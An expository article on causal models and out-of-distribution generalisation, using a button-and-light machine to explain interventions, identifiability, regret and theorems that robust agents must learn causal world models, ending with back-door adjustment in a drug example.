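# How the type and amount of training data affect the causal models agents learn, and how well those agents generalise out of distribution

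## Causal models, kinds of data and distribution shift

A causal model describes what influences what in a system, precisely enough to predict the result of changing part of it. In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to earn a reward, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. Most agents learn from data collected under one set of conditions and then have to act under another. How well they do depends partly on whether the data contained any information about cause and effect.

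Correlation alone is not enough to predict the effects of acting on a system. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well, although doubling a country's storks would not change its number of births. A statistical model's predictions hold while conditions stay the same, and an action changes those conditions.

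### A button and a light

Suppose that a machine has a button and a light, and that someone has kept records of it for years without ever touching it. Write X = 1 when the button is down and Y = 1 when the light is on. The records show these frequencies:

| | Light on (Y = 1) | Light off (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Button down (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Button up (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The light is on 80 per cent of the time when the button is down (0.4 out of 0.5), and 50 per cent of the time across all the records.

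Several different machines would produce this table. In a wired machine, the button switches the light through a somewhat unreliable connection. In a signal machine, the light comes on by itself and an attendant who sees it usually presses the button. In a timer machine, a hidden timer controls both the button and the light. The timer runs half the time, the button goes down whenever it runs, and the light matches the timer's state four times in five.

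Suppose an agent that earns a reward when the light comes on presses the button. In the wired machine, the light comes on with probability 0.8. In the signal and timer machines, the probability stays at 0.5 because the button does not affect the light. The agent should press the button in the wired machine and gains nothing by pressing it in the other two, but the records are identical for all three.

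### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The wired machine is X → Y, the signal machine is Y → X, and the timer machine is X ← U → Y, where U is the timer. A common cause such as U is called a confounder. It makes two variables correlate even where neither affects the other, and often nobody has recorded it.

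A graph is only qualitative. Adding the probability of each variable given its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) turns it into a full causal model, which the technical literature calls a causal Bayesian network. The probability of any complete state of the system is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ. For the wired machine the product is P(x) P(y | x), so the top left cell of the table is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For the signal machine it is P(y) P(x | y), which is again 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

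Both products work, so factorising alone does not make a model causal. That requires the further assumption that each factor stands for a separate process. *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes the factors as autonomous, meaning that the process that sets one variable does not change when somebody interferes with the process that sets another.

This assumption makes it possible to compute the effect of an action. The expression do(X = x) means that someone forces X to take the value x, whatever its usual causes would have made it do. The usual process for X no longer operates, so its factor drops out of the product, and every other factor stays as it was:

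P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all variables except X

for states in which X has the value x, and zero for all other states. This is the truncated factorisation. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use it as the test of whether a network deserves the name causal: the formula must give the right answer for every intervention.

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) works through a chain Z → X → Y, whose joint distribution is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x). Forcing X to x₀ removes the middle factor and leaves P(z) P(y | x₀). Y responds to the intervention, but Z keeps its old distribution. Observing that X equals x₀ would instead have been evidence about Z, because Z causes X.

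The same deletion gives the predictions for the button:

| Machine | Causal graph | Factor that do(X = 1) removes | P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | X → Y | P(x) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Signal | Y → X | P(x \| y) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Timer | X ← U → Y | P(x \| u) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the data include a confounder U, the formula can also be used to adjust for it. When U has arrows to both X and Y, and X has an arrow to Y, deleting the factor for X and summing over U gives P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | x, u). The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is confounded because it weights the P(y | x, u) terms by P(u | x) instead of P(u).

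### Watching, intervening and reading someone else's log

The button records are observational data, meaning that nobody set any variable from outside the system while they were collected. Interventional data come from periods when somebody did. A hard intervention, such as do(X = 1), forces a variable to a fixed value. A soft intervention changes how a variable is determined without fixing its value, so a new factor replaces the old one in the formula. Examples include tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to press the button, and adding noise to a sensor. Schölkopf and colleagues also point out a common intermediate case, in which conditions changed during data collection but nobody recorded what changed.

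Logs of an agent's actions are harder to classify as observational or interventional data. Each action was an intervention by whoever took it, but may be only an observation to a learner that reads the log later. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain when the distinction matters. Visits to the doctor correlate with illness, so P(illness | visit) is high, but sending a random person to the doctor does not make them ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) = P(illness). The two probabilities differ because feeling ill prompted the visits in the log. If the learner can observe everything that influenced the choice of action, and conditions on it, the conditional probabilities in the log equal the probabilities under intervention.

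An agent that learns from its own trials satisfies this condition, since it has access to its own inputs. A learner that studies another player's games of Go also satisfies it, because the learner and the player both see the whole board. A driving program that learns from a human driver may not satisfy it. If the human braked on seeing the tail light of the car ahead, but the dataset records only speeds and positions, the tail light is a hidden confounder.

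The damage can be severe enough to reverse the ranking of two treatments. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic whose patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, so treatment 0 is better for any positive Δ. With Δ = 0.2, no patients in the log recover under treatment 0, while 25 per cent of those given treatment 1 do. If everyone received treatment 0, 40 per cent would recover, compared with 20 per cent if everyone received treatment 1.

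Adding ages to this log would explain the puzzle but not solve it, because no patient under 0.8 received treatment 0. The log therefore contains no evidence about how younger patients respond to that treatment. A little randomness in the prescriptions would have provided some of this evidence.

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, build their datasets on this idea. They start from an expert policy π and mix in random actions:

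P(a | s) = (1 − σ) π(a | s) + σ ζ(a)

Here a is the action, s is the situation, and ζ is a source of random actions independent of the expert's intentions, for example a uniform draw. The interventional strength, σ, is the share of actions chosen at random. At σ = 0, the data contain only expert behaviour. At σ = 0.2, with a uniform draw between two available actions, the expert's preferred action still occurs 90 per cent of the time, but the alternative also occurs in every kind of situation in the data. This is a soft intervention on the policy, and it is usually much easier than forcing parts of the environment into fixed states.

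Video is at the other extreme, since most of it has no record of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes such passive observations from trajectories with action labels, such as a robot's log of its motor commands. Either kind of data can be used to train a world model, which predicts what happens next. A model trained on passive data learns how scenes tend to unfold, while one that takes the action as an input learns how the environment responds to the agent.

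### What unlimited data would settle, and what a sample settles

However many button records we collected, we could not distinguish the wired machine from the signal machine. Economists have called this kind of obstacle an identification problem since 1949, when Tjalling Koopmans proposed asking what one could infer from perfect knowledge of the distribution behind the observations, and treating the errors of finite samples separately. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that statistical problems shrink as the sample grows, but only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce identification problems.

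A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. In Pearl's formal definition, a quantity Q is identifiable under assumptions A if any two models that satisfy A and give the same distribution of the data also give the same value of Q. The wired and signal machines give the same distribution of the data but different values of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), so that quantity is not identifiable from the table alone. It becomes identifiable if we assume that the light cannot affect the button and that no hidden cause drives both, but the table cannot be used to test that assumption. Causal graphs that a given kind of data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and the graphs of all three machines belong to the same one.

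Estimation is the problem that arises because samples are finite. In 1,000 button records, about 500 have the button down, and the observed share of those with the light on will usually fall within 0.035 of the true 0.8. With 100,000 records the margin is about 0.0035. The extra records make the estimate of P(Y = 1 | X = 1) more accurate, but they don't help determine whether pressing the button turns the light on. In a hundred deliberate presses, the light would be on about 80 times in the wired machine and about 50 times in the others, so the wired machine would usually be easy to tell apart. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of samples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

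Even when a causal effect can be identified from the data, it must still be estimated well. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) simulated systems in which a treatment has a known effect, and changed only which extra variable the estimators were given. This was the confounder, a variable that carries the effect from treatment to outcome, a random influence on whether treatment is taken, or noisy measurements of the confounder. Each is enough to identify the effect under the assumptions built into the simulation, but none of the pretrained causal estimators they tested was the most accurate in every case, and the rankings varied substantially with the variable provided.

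### Distribution shift and regret

A distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well after such a shift without retraining. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts, any of which can change: the starting state, how states produce observations, how the agent's chosen actions are carried out, how the state responds to actions, and the reward. No single method performed best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and experiments they examined, so a claim of robustness is not very informative unless it specifies the kind of shift. They also warn that gaps in the data are commonly confused with changes in the environment.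 An agent may reach situations that its dataset hardly covers even though the environment has not changed.

Causal models are well suited to studying distribution shift because many shifts amount to interventions on the environment, in which something changes one process and leaves the rest alone. The change need not be deliberate, and could come from changing tastes, a new camera or a worn part. Richens and Everitt treat shifts as interventions, but note that some do not fit naturally, such as a change in which variables exist or a bias in which cases enter the sample.

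Suppose a program has learned to guess the state of the light from the state of the button, and is right 80 per cent of the time. A new attendant then presses the button at random, which is a soft intervention on X. In the wired machine the program is still right 80 per cent of the time, because the process that sets the light has not changed. In the signal and timer machines its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Accuracy could also fall to 50 per cent in the wired machine if the wire broke, so the fall alone does not identify the cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) makes the same point about medical data, where the relation between features and outcome may change because the mechanism, the mix of hidden causes or the selection of patients has changed, and each calls for a different remedy.

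The usual measure of how badly an agent copes is regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

δ = E[reward under the best policy] − E[reward under the agent's policy]

Errors in a causal model reduce reward only where they change what the agent does. Let light be worth 1 and darkness 0. In the wired machine, the best policy is to press, which earns 0.8. An agent that never presses earns 0.2 and has a regret of 0.6, while one that tosses a coin earns 0.5 and has a regret of 0.3. In the signal and timer machines, every policy earns 0.5, so regret is zero even for an agent that firmly believes the button works. If each press reduced the reward by 0.1, that agent's regret would be 0.1. An agent that confuses the signal machine with the timer machine loses nothing in either case, because the same actions are best in both machines.

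Anyone training such an agent needs to know which kinds of data reveal all of the causal model, or enough of it for the task, how much of that data is needed, and whether agents with more accurate causal models behave better after a shift. On the last question, Richens and Everitt proved that low regret across a wide enough range of shifts requires an approximately correct causal model. But when Ghosh and colleagues compared 1,240 trained models, the link between the accuracy of the learned graph and performance under shift disappeared once they held the share of random actions fixed.

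## What an agent must know to cope with a given set of shifts

Training an agent for changing conditions starts with listing the changes it must withstand, because they determine how much it needs to know about cause and effect. Some changes require no causal knowledge, while others require a nearly complete causal model.

Suppose that the machine with the button and the light runs by itself, and the agent only bets on the light. If it bets that the light is on, it earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If it declines to bet, it earns 0.6. It usually sees the button before choosing. From the old records it would learn to bet when the button is down, because the light is then on 80 per cent of the time, and to decline when the button is up. Whether that remains the best policy depends on what changes and on which machine the agent faces:

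| Change | Wired machine | Signal machine | Timer machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bet if the button is down | Bet if the button is down | Bet if the button is down |
| The agent can no longer see the button | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| An attendant presses the button at random | Bet if the button is down | Decline | Decline |
| The agent cannot see the button, and any timer sticks in the "on" state | Decline | Decline | Bet |

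The old records contain everything the agent needs for the first two rows, since P(Y | X) and P(Y) are the same in all three machines. To cope with the random attendant, it must also know whether the button affects the light. To cope with a stuck timer, it must know whether a timer controls the light, and how reliably. An agent that will face nothing worse than a broken camera doesn't need a causal model.

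### Why robust agents need a causal model

An agent with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for new conditions. Richens and Everitt proved the converse, that any agent able to do this must have learned an accurate causal model, however it was built or trained. The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, establishes only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the state of the system it controls. That function could be trivial, so the theorem does not prove that every good controller contains a model of its system, although people often cite it for this claim.

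Richens and Everitt describe the task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra nodes for the agent's decision and its utility (the reward). The agent observes some of the environment's variables and makes a decision. The utility is a known function of the decision and some of the variables.

The shifts they consider are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where the function f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include hard interventions, moving an object by a fixed distance, and flipping a yes-or-no variable. They also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random, so adding random noise qualifies. They exclude other soft interventions because some of these only make sense for certain graphs. For instance, making the button depend on the light would create a cycle in the wired machine.

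They proved three theorems about such tasks. If an agent's policies are optimal under every mixture of local interventions, those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility, for almost all environments. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its policies determine an approximate model P′ with

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

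where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The approximate graph may lack arrows that stand for weak effects. Finally, an approximate model is enough for good performance: if each of its conditional probabilities is within a small ε of the truth, one can derive policies from it whose regret grows linearly in ε.

The proofs rely on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. For example, we could hide the button from the betting agent and tell it that someone will force the button down with probability q, and will otherwise force the light off. In the wired machine, the light would then be on with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent declines when q is below 0.75 and bets when it is above. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the switch at 0.75 can calculate that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

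In the signal and timer machines, the agent would decline at every q, so the observer has to force the light on instead of off in the remaining cases. The light is then on with probability 0.5q + (1 − q), and the agent switches at q = 0.8, which implies P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the utility and work back through their causes until they have recovered the whole upstream model.

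The same example shows why the error grows with regret. If the agent's regret can be up to 0.03, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.7125 and q = 0.7875 in the wired machine, so the observer's estimate of the true 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. With a regret of at most 0.01, the estimate would lie between 0.787 and 0.814.

"Upstream of the utility" includes variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on these patients, so to assess their risks well from the start, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases, and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another, even though the diseases are hidden. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge to do this equally well.

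### What the theorems assume

The agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its task easier, since an agent that can cope without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge required for the easier task is therefore also required for the harder one. But this argument only supports the claim that a causal model is necessary. The claim that it is sufficient depends on the agent knowing the shift, because an agent with a perfect model of the wired machine will still lose money if the wire breaks and it can't find out. One criticism in *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is that the agent in effect has a sense organ outside the world, whereas real agents have to detect changes with sensors that are part of it.

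The set of shifts is also very large, because the agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, and such mixtures can produce any probability distribution over those variables. The proof also assumes that the agent can cope when some of its inputs are hidden. Richens and Everitt count hiding an input as a local intervention, which the same post disputes. Fixing a variable at a constant would hide its usual value from the agent, but would also disturb everything else that the variable influences.

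Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. Classification and prediction usually meet this condition, as does betting on the light. Pressing the button to turn the light on violates it, as do most tasks in robotics and reinforcement learning. They made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expected that they could drop it.

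Two further conditions exclude environments in which behaviour would reveal nothing. First, the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves. If declining the bet paid 1 instead of 0.6, the agent could always decline without knowing anything about the machine. Second, the theorems exclude a set of finely tuned environments that has measure zero, meaning that an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible probabilities and utilities has zero probability of being in the set. In the paper's example, X affects only the spread of Y, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so the best decision stays the same and an optimal agent can ignore X.

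Excluding the finely tuned cases barely limits the result when the agent is exactly optimal. When the agent has positive regret, environments close to those cases are also a problem, because the agent can be wrong about an effect that hardly changes expected utility without exceeding that regret.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

Most agents act on their surroundings, so assuming that an agent's decision doesn't change its environment would rule out most practical uses of the result. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment. The paper also applied the result to settings with several agents and to sequential tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state.

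Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), says this extension requires assuming that every arrow in the graph corresponds to a real dependence, that the observer knows which variables surround the decision in the graph, and that the agent's policies are exactly optimal. In one example, the decision influences X, and the question is whether X influences Y. The agent's choices imply that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when someone forces X to 0, and 0.1 when they force it to 1, so there must be an arrow from X to Y.

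That version of the method does not recover the probabilities of variables that the decision affects directly. It would therefore show what follows from a change in X, but not how reliably the agent's action changes X. Someone judging a robot would need to check the direct effects of its actions separately.

### New goals in an unchanged environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know if it stays in one environment but is given new goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. The rules by which the environment changes are fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

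They define the failure rate δ by comparison with the best possible agent: for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. They proved that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of this probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

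For P = 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals has an error of at most 0.1. The same limit applies to an agent that can handle 501 sub-goals with a failure rate of 0.9. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge of its environment even to succeed occasionally at long plans. Rare events are an exception, because a small absolute error can still be large relative to a tiny probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent's goals concern only the next step, even an optimal policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

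An agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to new goals. Suppose the button and the light can both change within a single time step. An agent that knows the probability of each combination after each of its own actions can plan for any goal involving them. But those probabilities are compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between the button and the light, so the agent cannot predict from them what will happen when somebody else takes control of the button. Richens and colleagues use the same argument, with two variables X and Y, to show that adapting to new environments depends on causal relations that an agent can ignore if only its goals change.

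A list of requirements should therefore separate new tasks from new conditions. A warehouse robot that has to fetch different items needs to know what its movements do. If other machines may start moving the shelves, the robot also needs to know how the parts of the warehouse affect one another.

### Average performance and unannounced shifts

A guarantee for every shift or goal is hard to obtain, since testers usually measure average performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that low average regret is enough to draw conclusions about an agent's knowledge, even if the agent chooses its actions partly at random. In one family of tests, the agent takes an action n times in a given state. Beforehand, it bets on whether a particular next state will follow at most k times or more than k times.

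Suppose one side of such a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the agent chooses the worse side with probability w, its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6w, a proportional loss of 0.75w. A loss of 3 per cent means it chooses the worse side only 4 per cent of the time. If the odds are 0.51 to 0.49, the same loss means it chooses the worse side about three-quarters of the time. Average regret is therefore informative about an agent's knowledge only if enough of the tests have a clearly better option.

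For the family of tests with n repetitions, Nayebi proved that the average error in the transition probabilities recovered from the policy is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n)

where δ̄ is the average proportional regret, and t and c depend on a margin that separates clear bets from near coin-flips. With a margin of 0.3, t is 2 and c is 0.75. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 on tests with 400 repetitions would then have an average error of at most about 0.14. The average can conceal much larger errors in individual transitions.

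If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, these are the probabilities of the next state under do(action). They do not generally determine the causal relations between variables that change together. They are also not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

Nayebi also considered agents that see only part of the state. Here, simple bets show which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not how likely. Comparing each bet with lotteries that have known odds reveals the probability itself, much as the sure payment of 0.6 did in the example with the light. These agents also need memory. If two histories end with the same observation but the best bets are opposite, and the odds are clear in both cases, an agent that stores the histories in the same way must do badly on at least one.

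In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues removed the label identifying which shift has occurred, so the agent must work out which environment it is in from its own history alone. Suppose good policies in two environments pass through the same state, but the actions that are right in one are wrong in the other. If a single agent is close to optimal in both, the distribution of its memory contents at that state must differ between the two environments.

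The minimum difference between the two distributions depends on the regret ε, the probability ρ of reaching the state, the difference g in value between right and wrong actions, and a discount factor d for the delay before the agent reaches the state. If d is the same in both environments, the total variation distance between the distributions, which runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate, is at least 1 − 2ε/(ρdg). With ρ = 0.9, d = 0.8, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.036, the distance is at least 0.8.

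An agent whose goal is to have the light on would need to make this kind of separation between a wired machine and one with reversed wiring, in which pressing the button turns the light off. It would not need to do so for the signal and timer machines. Because memory can only store what the agent has experienced, the agent must have had some chance to tell the environments apart before the crucial decision. To handle an unannounced shift, an agent therefore needs both a causal model and an opportunity to detect the shift.

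An agent can have separate memories for two environments without having a full model of either. To prove that an agent's memory contains the local effects of its actions, Yamin and colleagues had to add the condition that the memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals. They chose these goals to test one-step predictions.

Even unlimited observations may not identify a shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads three times in four. Somebody might be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails, and the resulting frequencies would be the same. Their proposed agent therefore keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the environment and the possible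 shifts, and updates it after each observation. They proved that this addition preserves an important mathematical property of ordinary planning problems, so existing planning algorithms still apply. The agent must start with a causal model and a set of candidate shifts.

### What does not follow from the theorems

The theorems establish that an observer could calculate a causal model from the agent's policies. This is a claim about behaviour, and none of these results shows how an agent represents its knowledge. The Alignment Forum post argues that the term "world model" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a distinct component that the agent consults when it makes decisions. It compares the result with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics, by which anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility function, even if nothing in their head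 corresponds to one. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem about goals has the same limit, since it does not establish that the agent uses its model to plan.

The main proofs also assume that the observer can query the agent without limit and receive exact answers. More realistically, each query would return only one action, sampled from the policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists as an open problem how many experiments would then determine the graph and the probabilities to a given accuracy. The observer must also know the agent's utility function. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and the model, because many combinations would produce the same behaviour.

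The theorems also don't guarantee that any training method will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this won't help if the training data do not identify the model. The theorems are more useful for showing which agents cannot be robust. If an agent's causal model is badly wrong, its regret will be high under some mixture of local interventions, though the agent may encounter that mixture often or never.

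### Agents that face only a few kinds of shift

Most agents need to withstand only a short list of changes, fewer than the full theorem assumes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned some of the causal model, but they do not prove how much. Nayebi's results show that nothing forces an agent to draw a distinction that its tasks never test. For the random attendant, it is enough to know P(Y | do(X)), and the agent need not know whether the light causes the button or a timer causes both. However, such limited knowledge offers no assurance about changes that are not on the list.

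Watching the agent perform well in training does little to fill this gap. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an observer who has seen an agent's behaviour before a shift can predict its decisions afterwards. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment. The observer also knows those effects, but not the rest of the model.

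Suppose that the outcome Y is either good (1) or bad (0), and that someone is about to force a variable Z to the value z. In the simplest case, where the agent sees nothing else before deciding, the observer can be sure that it will not choose decision b if there is an alternative a for which

P(Z = z, Y = 1 | do(a)) + P(Z = z, Y = 0 | do(b)) > 1

Both probabilities refer to the training environment. The condition is strict because training shows the effect of z only in cases where Z had that value. In the other cases, the agent's model might predict that a would succeed or that it would fail if Z were forced to z, and the same is true of b. If Z equals z no more than half the time under either decision, the sum cannot exceed 1, and the observer cannot rule out anything.

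Bellot and colleagues apply this to a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system will now treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the training patients had. Among those training patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The observer still cannot rule out treatment 0, because the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Under the system's internal model, treatment 1 could be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the sum would have been 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

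The range widens if the system's model is only approximately right about the training environment. If the model's predictions can differ from the truth by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the limits extend to 0.55 worse and 0.88 better. Evidence from additional environments, in which someone has already set some of the relevant variables, narrows the range as long as the model is accurate there too.

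In the worst case, the system learns only that the process behind blood pressure will change, not how. Then no amount of data on its behaviour in training will rule out either treatment. Data on the new patients can help, but in an example where the share with high blood pressure rises from 40 to 90 per cent, Bellot and colleagues' bounds still leave both treatments possible.

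## Checking whether the data can reveal the causal model

After listing what an agent must know about cause and effect, the designer's next step is to check whether the available kind of data could supply that knowledge, however large the sample. Records of two variables, such as the button and the light, are usually not enough to determine which one causes the other. Data on a third variable can help, depending on how the three are causally related.

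### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables X, Z and Y can form a chain (X → Z → Y), a fork (X ← Z → Y) or a collider (X → Z ← Y). Suppose that in the chain each variable is 0 or 1, X is equally likely to be either, Z matches X 80 per cent of the time, and Y matches Z 80 per cent of the time. X and Y then agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so they are correlated. But among records with the same value of Z, Y matches Z 80 per cent of the time whatever the value of X, so X and Y are independent given Z.

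In a fork where Z is 1 half of the time and X and Y each match Z four times in five, every combination of values has the same probability as in the chain. No number of records could therefore distinguish the fork from the chain. The reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y, fits equally well.

Conditioning on the middle variable, Z, removes the correlation between X and Y in a chain or a fork, but creates one in a collider. For example, let X and Y be two coin tosses, and let Z be a bell that rings if either coin lands heads. The tosses are independent overall, but not among the cases where the bell rang. In those cases, if Y is tails, X must be heads, whereas if Y is heads, X is heads only half of the time.

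The rule for larger graphs is d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if the path runs through a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or through a collider when neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set. Bareinboim and colleagues state that an open path guarantees dependence in at least one distribution that fits the graph, but not in all of them. To infer a graph from independences, we therefore have to assume faithfulness, which means that open paths do produce dependence and do not cancel out.

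Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. If there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds, observational data therefore determine which variables have an arrow between them and the direction of some of the arrows.

An experiment can distinguish between causal models in the same equivalence class. If someone forces Z to 1, the chain predicts that Y is 1 in 80 per cent of cases while X stays at 50 per cent. The reversed chain predicts 80 per cent for X and 50 per cent for Y. If someone forces X instead, the fork predicts 50 per cent for both Z and Y.

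Forcing X leaves Z and Y at their usual 50 per cent in both the fork and the reversed chain, so that experiment cannot tell the two graphs apart. Forcing Z can, because it raises both X and Y to 80 per cent in the fork but raises only X in the reversed chain. The graphs that remain possible after a given set of experiments form an interventional equivalence class, an idea that *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) traces to Hauser and Bühlmann (2012).

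### The causal hierarchy theorem

Hidden causes make the problem harder. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers: what one observation suggests about another, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the facts in a lower layer almost never determine all the facts in a higher one.

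"Almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. The finely tuned environments that Richens and Everitt exclude also have measure zero. In one exception, a fair coin sets X and Y copies X, so observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual.

Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution but different intervention effects. Where the original variables influence one another, the proof replaces those influences with a single hidden variable that sets them all, much as the timer sets both the button and the light.

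Where the variables do not influence one another, the proof adds an effect that never appears in the records. In one example, half of patients have hidden trait A and half, independently, have hidden trait B. Doctors treat only patients who have both traits or neither. Patients with A always recover, and those with neither trait never do. Patients with only B would recover if treated, but none are. Treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

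Causal inference from observations is still possible under the theorem, but it needs assumptions that exclude some of the rival models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers justify some of these assumptions by expert knowledge, and others by arguing that they exclude only a negligible, "measure zero" set of models. The second justification is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the models very close to the excluded ones are not negligible, and a finite sample may not distinguish the two groups.

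### Back-door adjustment

If we know enough of the graph, we can sometimes calculate an effect without an experiment. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give an example in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nobody records resistance, but it often causes hypertension, which doctors do record. They usually prescribe a drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Their model implies these survival rates:

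| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Everyone, as recorded | 100% | 74.1% | 32.0% |

The bottom row makes the drug look excellent. But about 74 per cent of the patients who took it had hypertension, compared with 3 per cent of those who did not, so the row mostly compares resistant patients with non-resistant ones. Back-door adjustment weights both groups by their shares of the whole population:

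- P(survive | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25
- P(survive | do(no drug)) = 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40

Giving everyone the drug would therefore lower survival by 15 percentage points.

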